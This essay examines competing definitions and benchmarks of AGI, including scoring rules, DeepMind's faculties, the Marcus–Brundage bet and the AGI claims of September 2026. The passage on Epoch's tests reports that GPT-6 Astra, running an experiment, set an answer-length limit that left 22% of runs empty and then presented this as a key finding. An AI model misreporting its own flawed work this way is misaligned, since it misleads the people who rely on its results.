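A jagged set of scores can also make one weakness look like several. GPT-5 lost 43 points. Storage accounts for 10, and at least 16 more came from handling images and sound: 6 under visual processing, 4 under auditory processing, and all 6 of the points it lost under working memory. Slow or inaccurate perception also accounts for some of the points it lost on induction and speed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities depend on each other and that many of the tests use several at once. Perception therefore affects much more of the total than the 20% assigned to visual and auditory processing, and a single improvement in vision could raise four or five of the ability scores together.

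### The same row under different rules

How far GPT-5 was from AGI depends heavily on the rule for combining the ten numbers.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the ten scores | 27 | 57 |
| Give storage 20% and divide the other 80% equally | 24 | 51 |
| Count the abilities with 9 points or more | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Take the lowest ability | 0 | 0 |

Adding the scores assumes that a point gained in one ability makes up for a point lost in any other. GPT-5 could lose its 4 points for vision, gain 4 for hearing and still have 57. Giving storage 20% of the weight still lets gains in one ability make up for losses in another, and changes only how large the gain must be. GPT-5 scored zero on storage and 57 of a possible 90 points on the other nine abilities, so its total falls to 80 × 57/90, or about 51.

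Counting abilities above a bar makes sense if an ability is useful only once it is good enough, as a translator is useful only if reliable. The drawback is that GPT-5's 7 for reasoning then counts for no more than its 0 for storage. If the bar were 7 instead of 9, GPT-5 would pass on four abilities.

Using the lowest ability score as the overall score assumes that nothing can compensate for a missing ability. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities, but both models get the same overall score under this rule.

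A compromise is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. This average, the geometric mean, drops sharply when any score is low. GPT-5 again gets 0, because its storage score is 0. A single point for storage, awarded by hand, would have raised its result to about 49%, so the rule is too unstable to be much use here.

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ability scores together, but they also compare intelligence to an engine whose power is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components", which supports taking the lowest score instead. Khoja and Hiscott similarly write that a full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

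The equal weights can be criticised in the same way, since nobody has shown that musical judgement should count as much as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other schemes could also be reasonable. The choice of weights greatly affects the score. If each ability must count for between 5% and 20%, GPT-5's score can range from 41% to about 76%, depending on whether its worst or best abilities get the most weight.

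The choice of weights doesn't affect a system that gets full marks on everything, since it scores 100% under any weights. The dispute about weights is therefore a dispute about proto-AGI. Any row where GPT-5 lost points is enough to show that it was not an AGI by this definition, but the claim that it was 57% of the way there depends on the weights and on the assumption that each remaining point is about as hard to earn as the last. Khoja and Hiscott forecast a score above 95%, which also depends on the weights, though less than the 57% figure does. A system with that score could still lose almost five points, all of them in storage, so half-working long-term memory might be enough.

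### DeepMind's ten faculties and no total

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues complained that earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems robustly with people. Eight of their own ten faculties are basic building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
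- reasoning
- metacognition, the knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching approach

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight at once.

The two lists of ten abilities overlap less than one might expect. Burnell and colleagues put factual knowledge under memory, divide reading and writing between perception and generation, and have no separate category for mathematics. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from the Hendrycks list's rows for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The Hendrycks list has no separate rows for attention, metacognition or executive functions, and it gives planning one point. Deciding what counts as a separate ability has the same effect as choosing weights, but is harder to notice.

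In the first of three testing stages, the system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Some tasks should be easy for people and others at the limit of human ability. They should also come in several formats, because format alone can raise or lower scores. An independent body should check both the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people takes the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. This group is less exclusive than the "well-educated adult" of the Hendrycks definition, in which a perfect score represents someone "highly proficient" in everything tested.

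The last stage ranks the system's scores against the distribution of human scores. If it does better at memory tasks than 730 of 1,000 people, it is at the 73rd percentile for memory. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each reported with its uncertainty. That uncertainty comes from badly made tasks, tests that don't isolate the intended faculty, and possible variation in a model's answers to the same question.

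Even without a grand total, each faculty still needs one score made from many tasks. The simplest method is to combine the task results directly. Burnell and colleagues think a statistical model such as item-response theory might be better, because it estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together instead of treating every question alike. With either method, a strength can hide a weakness within a faculty. Their "memory" faculty covers both knowledge of facts and memory for particular events, so a model that recalls more history than any historian could reach a high percentile for memory while retaining nothing from its conversations. The Hendrycks list would show this weakness because it has separate rows for storage and retrieval.

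Percentiles also exaggerate small differences on easy tasks. If 90% of people answer every question correctly, a system that makes one mistake ranks in the bottom 10%.

### Results since March 2026

The DeepMind paper profiles hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues thought existing benchmarks were not good enough to profile real ones, and saw the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind therefore offered $200,000 in prizes on the data-science site Kaggle for new tests of those five abilities. Entries closed in April.

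One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at the Indian-founded media and technology group Eros. It checks whether a model's stated confidence is accurate and whether the model declines to answer when it is unsure. The distinction matters because a model could learn to write "I am 60% sure" without that affecting what it does next. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) reports that the team ran the test on eight models, with questions from mathematics, logic and factual knowledge.

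Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize in the executive-functions track. One of its two designers, writing as zxsimon, describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farming games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote that it "must finish what I started" and kept building. In the battle games, Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn, then spent about ten turns retesting worse ones, until the rules reversed and its discovery became useless.

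All five people who tried the games found them trivial, but five volunteers are far from a representative sample. As zxsimon acknowledges, a model's result depends on how well the prompt brings out its ability, and there is no evidence yet that doing well at the games predicts doing well at real work.

In November 2026 a DeepMind team that included several of the framework's designers released a test of basic reliability, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three variations. The strictest score credits a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly in each of four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers.

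GPT-6.2 Astra led the 18 models, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and every question correctly in 92.4% of families, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. On the second, stricter measure, Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the models, so the weakness that lowered GPT-5's score so much in 2025 has shrunk but remains. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reported significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months.

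If Astra's mistakes were random slips, at a rate of 2.2% per answer, it would get 16 in a row right about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, which suggests that its errors are concentrated in a few families that are consistently hard for it.

It is unclear whether a person would do better. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the designers had kept only original questions that at least three of four raters got right. If the raters' errors were random slips, a typical rater would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, which would raise that figure, but a fair comparison would require people to answer all 16 under the same conditions as the models.

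### At or above the median on everything

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately but far from true of all ten together, as a calculation with simple, made-up numbers can illustrate.

Suppose each of ten abilities follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they were independent of one another, being above the median on all ten would be like tossing ten heads in a row:

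(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

About 1 person in 1,000 would pass. Real abilities are not independent, since people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. So suppose instead that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. This is the same as treating each score as the sum of two equally variable parts:

score on ability i = G + Sᵢ

Here G is the general part of a person's score, shared across all ten abilities, and Sᵢ is the part specific to ability i. Both come from the same bell curve centred on zero. A person is above the median on ability i when Sᵢ is greater than −G, and passes the whole test when −G is smaller than all ten S values. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −G is one more draw from it, making eleven in total. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of passing is 1 in 11.

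By symmetry, 1 person in 11 is also below the median on everything. A system exactly at the median on all ten faculties would therefore equal or beat only about 9% of people in every respect, and the other 91% would each be better at something. If the system were instead at the 99th percentile on all ten, at most 1% of people would exceed it on any one faculty, so at most 10% would exceed it on at least one. The DeepMind paper's claim that such a system matches almost anyone is therefore fair.

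Requiring every feature at once is much stricter than it sounds. "The human median" suggests a test that half of humanity would pass, but with the numbers in this example, ten people in eleven would fail. If the abilities were uncorrelated, the bar would have to be at about the 7th percentile on each one for half of people to pass. The same problem affects the Hendrycks definition, which is based on abilities that well-educated people frequently have. If each of ten unrelated abilities were found in 80% of those people, only 11% would have all ten.

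A defender of the strict rule can say that it was never meant for grading individuals. People with different weaknesses can cover for each other when they work together, while a million copies of one model all have the same gap. It may be sensible to ask more of a system that will do a million people's work than of any one of those people. But this argument justifies the rule by how the system will be used, and a system that fails the rule may still be more evenly capable than most adults.

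### Tests made for people

The CHC abilities are patterns in how people differ, and a machine need not follow them. The number of digits a person can repeat is a useful sign of how well they can hold information in mind while thinking, but a text file can store a million digits without being able to think. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned a point for fast arithmetic, which a pocket calculator would also earn.

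Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so human cognition is the natural place to start. They prefer tests that isolate narrow abilities because broad tasks leave more room for contortions. They also cite studies in which many different abilities of AI systems rise together with the computing power used in training, which looks a little like the general factor in people. But abilities did not all rise together in their own results, where mathematics went from 4 to 10 while storage stayed at zero. They also concede that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral.

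Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities the list leaves out. Psychologists have decades of evidence about how people's test scores relate to success at work, but zxsimon points out that little such evidence exists for language models. Until it does, a low score on attention is a reason to check for problems in long tasks, but it doesn't measure how serious they will be.

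### Questions the model has already seen

The two frameworks make opposite choices about whether to publish their test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues publish example tasks and let anyone do the grading, so sceptics can check a score themselves. But the examples are now online, and later models have probably trained on them. Rewording the questions helps, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress that solving the published examples doesn't count as solving the task.

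Burnell and colleagues prefer to keep the questions private, which protects the questions but requires outsiders to trust whoever holds them. They also recommend an independent audit, and there is good reason for one because DeepMind sells its own models. Humanity's First Exam is a partial compromise, with 112 public questions and 432 private ones, and Google's models did not come first on it.

Scores for knowledge and mathematics, where GPT-5 did best, are the easiest to inflate because the training text contains many questions and answers in those subjects. Storage tasks are much harder to leak because they test recall of something that happened after training.

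## How high the bar for weak AGI is set

Private tests and a good human sample don't determine what result is good enough. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

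Anyone who sets a threshold for weak AGI has to decide five things: whom to compare the system with, which tasks count, what share of them it must pass, under what conditions (time, cost, tools and reliability), and how much it must do on its own. People who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether a system is a weak AGI because they have decided one of these differently.

### The Levels of AGI

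*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by eight Google DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg, replaced the single threshold with a grid of generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance levels start at 0, for things like calculators, which the researchers don't count as AI. Level 1, "Emerging", means "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human", and Level 2, "Competent", means "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults". Expert and Exceptional systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

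Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023, including ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as Level 1, or "Emerging AGI". The chatbots reached the Competent level at writing short essays and simple code, but only the Emerging level at most other tasks, such as mathematics and factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues labelled every higher level of general AI "not yet achieved", and kept that label in the September 2025 version.

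If weak AGI means Emerging AGI, it has existed since 2023. But Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches what most people had meant by AGI, and others put weak AGI between the two levels. A table in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines "weak" AGI as general-purpose AI at the average human level, "partial" AGI as expert-level with limited autonomy, and "full" AGI as doing roughly all intellectual work on its own. Its weak AGI falls between Emerging and Competent because an average person does better than an unskilled one at most things and worse than the median skilled one.

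*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates the grid highly for making generality explicit. It criticizes the grid for giving too little detail on how percentiles relate to levels, and for having no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

### The main positions

Legg later set two simpler bars on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025. He used "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. "Full AGI" could also do what only exceptional people can, such as inventing a new theory in physics.

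OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this definition to their Exceptional level, three levels above Emerging. The definition has also played a part in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so its wording has mattered commercially.

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They named ten tasks and, according to the AGI Society, counted success at eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, sets the lowest recent bar and answers yes. Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work, sets one of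 the highest.

| Bar | Compared with | Tasks | Share | Conditions | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Unskilled people | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Most, no figure | Tools left open | Graded separately |
| Competent AGI | Median skilled adult | Same | Most, no figure | Tools left open | Graded separately |
| Minimal AGI | Typical people | Cognitive things people typically do | Nearly all | Not fixed | Not fixed |
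| OpenAI Charter | People in general | Economically valuable work | Most | Not fixed | "Highly autonomous" |
| Educated adult (Hendrycks definition) | Well-educated adult | Ten abilities | All | No workarounds for weak abilities | Not required |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | From ordinary filmgoers to prizewinners | Ten named tasks | Eight of ten | Reliability, and a time limit on one task | Required for three tasks |
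| *Nature* commentary | Individual people | Broad range of cognitive tasks | Enough, no figure | Not fixed | Not required |
| Epoch AI's staff standard | Its own employees | Its own work | Everything an employee must get right | Real files and tools | Works unaided |

### Which people

The word "skilled" raises the bar a lot. Suppose that 5% of adults can program and that all of them do it better than everyone else. The median programmer is then better at programming than 97.5% of adults, so a system would have to beat that share of adults to be Competent. It could beat the typical adult by writing a few lines of code that run.

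Todd defends the skilled baseline by arguing that employers hire specialists, not random people, so beating random people "isn't very interesting". This is a good reason to use that baseline when asking whether AI will take over jobs, but a poor one when asking whether a system has the kind of intelligence people have, since plenty of intelligent people would fail at most specialist jobs.

The Competent standard is higher than its name suggests, because no person has ever met it across most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues compare the system with a different group of people for each task, and an average lawyer isn't also an average accountant, chemistry teacher and Hungarian translator. Legg's minimal AGI is much closer to a description of a person, because it requires only what most people can do.

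### Which tasks

Morris and colleagues say that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but shouldn't be required for AGI, partly because robotics seems to lag behind non-physical AI. The wording of OpenAI's Charter makes no such exception, and a great deal of valuable work is physical. But Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

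The Charter's bar has the advantage of being measurable in money, but Morris and colleagues argue that some abilities linked with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. *AGI Defined*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that the Charter's definition would have described the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when agriculture accounted for 70% of the world's work.

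The engine is not a counterexample, because somebody had to drive the tractor and decide when to plough, and the definition requires high autonomy. But it does show that what counts as "most economically valuable work" changes over time. When machines take over a job, it usually gets cheaper, and people move to jobs that machines can't yet do. A system could therefore do most of the work of 2018 and still not outperform people at most of what they are paid for in 2030.

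OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark that comes close to testing its own bar. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues based the tasks on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models were approaching these experts' performance when the benchmark launched and beat the human baseline shortly afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*.

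This did not mean that the models could do the 44 jobs, since much of a professional's job is finding out what the task is. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* explains that tasks in this kind of benchmark are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores suggest that workers will hand more of their tasks to AI, not that AI can replace the workers.

### What share

Morris and colleagues are vague about what share of tasks a system must perform well. It must reach a given level of performance on "most" tasks. When they discuss testing, they say that a system that passes the "majority" of a future benchmark can count as general for practical purposes. They decline to give a figure, but expect "a very high percentage", probably below 100%. A system that passes 70% of the tasks would pass a majority but not a very high percentage.

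Any percentage also depends on how the testers divide up the list of tasks. If 60 of 100 tasks involve writing or code, a system that can do only those passes most of the list. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), count domains instead, and one of their generality levels covers agents that can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains. This keeps a domain with many tasks from deciding the result, but the count still depends on how the domains are defined.

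On the podcast, Legg proposed a test with no set percentage. Testers would first give the system a large set of tasks that ordinary people can do. If it passed, a team would spend months looking for any other typical task that it failed. If the team found none, the system would count as AGI for practical purposes. The table lists the share as "nearly all" because one convincing failure would disqualify a system.

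Marcus and Brundage do give a figure, so it matters what the ten tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its twists and when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything
- do much the same with a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications
- learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
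- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human involvement
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays, on the same terms
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, on the same terms
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Most people could do the film task, but hardly anyone could make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so the list mixes a weak bar with a very strong one. A system that fails at both the book and the screenplay must succeed at everything else to reach eight, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. Any system that reaches eight must therefore do at least one thing that almost no human has done. Someone could reasonably accept eight as strong evidence of AGI while denying that AGI requires anything so difficult.

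### Time, cost, tools and reliability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, at a chosen rate of success, usually 50% or 80%. The same model gets a longer time at 50% than at 80%, so a claim that AI can do a day's work means little without the rate. A worker who failed at every second job would not last long. Small differences in reliability also multiply. If a job has ten steps, and an error in any of them ruins it, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of jobs, while one at 99% finishes about 90%. (Systems that notice and repair their errors do better than this.)

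In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, Naam argues that even the 80% figures overstate what the models can do. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to grade each one as a success or a failure. According to Naam, usage data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI manages much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's real-world figure at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

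The bar also depends on which tools the humans can use. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools in the comparison, and suggest that it may depend on the task. A self-driving car, for example, should perhaps be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who it would replace. A reader of Todd's essay objected that human ability is an arbitrary yardstick because it varies with tools, since a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable again with Mathematica. This objection applies to bars that mention only "humans", but not to those that specify the tools.

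Whether cost matters depends on the purpose. Todd is interested in AI that does most remote work for no more than a skilled person would charge. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000, which would count heavily against it by Todd's standard but wouldn't matter by Legg's.

### How much autonomy

The Charter builds autonomy into its definition of AGI, and *Keep the Future Human* does the same for "full" AGI. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from "No AI" through "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Consultant" up to "AI as an Agent", which works with full autonomy. Better systems make the higher levels possible, but people choose the level for each use, and a school may have good reasons to choose no AI. Morris and colleagues also count a system as AGI once it has shown that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it.

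*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. In its running example, the agent's model, tools and working environment stay fixed and only the user's role changes, from operating the agent to observing it. By this account, a developer could make a system more "highly autonomous" by removing the step at which a person approves its actions, and it would be odd if that turned the system into an AGI.

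*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) criticizes scales like these for describing what people allow a system to do and leaving out its capacity to direct itself. A model might complete very long tasks on request and never start anything unasked. A definition could require either the ability to finish work without help or the tendency to set goals of its own. The Charter seems to require only the ability to finish work, since an employee who does excellent work when asked is still valuable. Its bar is easier to apply if "highly autonomous" means that the system can do the work without a person correcting it, whatever permissions it has in a particular product.

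Chen and colleagues require no autonomy. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when people consulted it, and argue that a system doesn't have to initiate anything to be intelligent.

### The argument that human-level AI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist, all at the University of California, San Diego. Their argument assumes that people have general intelligence. No person is good at everything or free from error, so general intelligence can't require universal ability or perfection. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do, and Chen and colleagues want the same evidence to count for machines. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now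 artificial systems with general intelligence.

Some of the evidence comes from a Turing test in March 2025, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The rest comes from difficult work, such as winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helping to prove new theorems, and solving problems from PhD exams. Chen and colleagues hold that only superintelligence would require beating the best experts at nearly everything, and complain about sceptics who raise a new objection after each success.

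One published reply denies that people and language models are comparable. It argues that the concept of intelligence comes from people, whose minds nobody fully understands, whereas engineers designed language models to predict tokens and know that this is what they do. It concludes that it is a mistake to treat both as black boxes and compare their outputs.

Knowing how something works does not by itself make it less intelligent, though. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, nobody would conclude that people don't think. The reply is stronger as a warning about evidence. Human abilities tend to come together, so a person who passes a law exam can nearly always follow a story and remember last week. A model may pass the exam without those other abilities, so testers have to check each ability they would take for granted in a person.

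The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) disagrees with Chen and colleagues on some details but objects more to the question itself. It also points out that they slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". This matters because the capitalised term has its own definitions, including the Charter's, and most of them set a higher bar. Chen and colleagues make a strong case for weak AGI, but it does not support a claim that OpenAI has met its own definition.

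### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun rejects the shared premise. In December 2025 he said there is no such thing as general intelligence because human intelligence is highly specialised. In a 2026 paper, he and three colleagues argued that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. If he is right, comparing a machine with people cannot show that it is general.

LeCun's argument includes a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Treat each as either on or off, and call any rule that gives a yes or no for every pattern a visual task:

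possible patterns = 2^1,000,000

possible tasks = 2^(2^1,000,000)

A brain has about 10^14 connections between neurons. If each stores 32 bits, the brain stores about 3.2 × 10^15 bits and can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states. A brain in one state carries out one rule, so people could learn only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. We don't notice the others because we can't imagine them.

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those tasks are rules that assign yes or no to each image without any pattern. The shortest description of a typical one is about 2^1,000,000 bits long, far more than any physical machine could store, so every possible intelligence fails at them. Legg and Hutter's measure gives less weight to environments with longer descriptions, so rules like these get practically none. Demis Hassabis made a similar reply to LeCun, saying that LeCun had confused general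 intelligence with universal intelligence.

Chen and colleagues mention the view that even people lack general intelligence. They call it coherent and philosophically interesting, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. They could have added that a bar such as Legg's works equally well whether we call people general or merely versatile, because it compares a system with people over tasks that people do.

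LeCun's objection weakens definitions that claim to measure generality itself, and it is a useful reminder that human abilities reflect what our ancestors needed. People, for example, play chess poorly compared with a cheap computer. The 2026 paper proposes aiming instead for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and also do things people can't. This goal emphasizes fast learning, as Chollet does, but it keeps the human baseline, and someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

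### Which bars current systems have cleared

Today's leading systems easily pass the Emerging bar, which much weaker chatbots passed in 2023. They also pass the bar set by Chen and colleagues, which the models of early 2026 met.

AI models have not passed Epoch AI's test. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee, and only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented this as a key finding about the models it was testing.

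Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that November's round included newer models, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach contractor level in analysing a data centre.

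"None on any task" is partly a result of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Hong and colleagues had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates the removal of such tasks. As long as Epoch removes the tasks AI can do, AI will keep failing the ones that remain. The scores are more informative than this result. If the two rounds were marked the same way, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month. Most adults would presumably fail these tasks too, so the result is little evidence for or against weak AGI at an average human level.

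It does count against current systems meeting the Charter's bar, because Epoch's work is digital, well documented and done by people who know how to use AI, so it should be among the easier kinds to automate. Physical work is further behind. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, more than double GPT-6 Astra's score, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, but that simulation is far from physical work such as plumbing. No current system outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

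Models also can't meet the educated-adult bar until they have reliable long-term learning, because it requires full marks on storage. The same gap counts against minimal AGI. Legg's team of testers would only have to find one thing that most people can do and models can't, and most people get better at a job over their first months. Nobody has published such a search, so this is a judgement based on the evidence about memory and learning.

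Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, sets a related bar. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard, which seemed to have no public instructions, into a game console, and it wrote six working games at the first attempt. Mollick still judged it "almost" AGI, because many tasks have important parts at which it falls well behind people.

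No one can check whether a system qualifies as Competent AGI, because Morris and colleagues never specified the tasks or what share of them it must perform. GDPval and Epoch's test therefore support opposite answers, and neither is the benchmark Morris and colleagues had in mind.

The Marcus–Brundage bet runs until the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide it. The proof-conversion task looks done. OpenAI's models put the local smoothing proof into Lean within a day, and Astra did the same for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The video-game task is close to done. Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

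The coding task is harder to judge. More than 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 spent eight days building an operating system that starts up on a laptop, which is impressive, but Marcus and Brundage asked for bug-free code. Whether the Nobel-calibre discovery task has been met may depend on whether the judges count mathematics as science, because the Navier–Stokes solution is about as famous a result as they could ask for.

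That solution came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with it, since abilities spread over several systems don't belong to any one of them. The judges could find that eight of the ten tasks were done by the end of 2027 even if no single model had done all eight.

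## Whether there is a threshold at all

All of these definitions assume that a threshold is worth drawing. This became a practical matter in September 2026, because prominent people announced that AI had crossed the threshold without saying where it was.

### The claims of September 2026

At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. When a reporter asked whether this was an official announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026). Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

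In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". The AGI Society quotes him as saying in the same interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). The September post did not mention that test. On an earnings call between the two statements, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived*, Huang called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, but most people call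 an AI that is general only for certain tasks narrow AI.

Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). ARC Prize, whose benchmark had produced the most striking number, declined to call Astra AGI. The benchmark's games are closed worlds with fixed rules, while ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

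On 10 September the AGI Society, which organizes the yearly AGI conferences, compared the public evidence on Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Some, such as Turing's, need only a keyboard. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. Others need a body, such as the Coffee Test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The comparison also covers Nilsson's employment test, Atari games, self-driving cars and the Marcus–Brundage tasks.

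Nobody had run Astra itself on some of these tests. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society separated direct evaluations of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. It concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI. This does not mean that Astra would fail the tests, since a missing result may mean only that nobody has run the test, for example by putting the model in a robot and having it make coffee.

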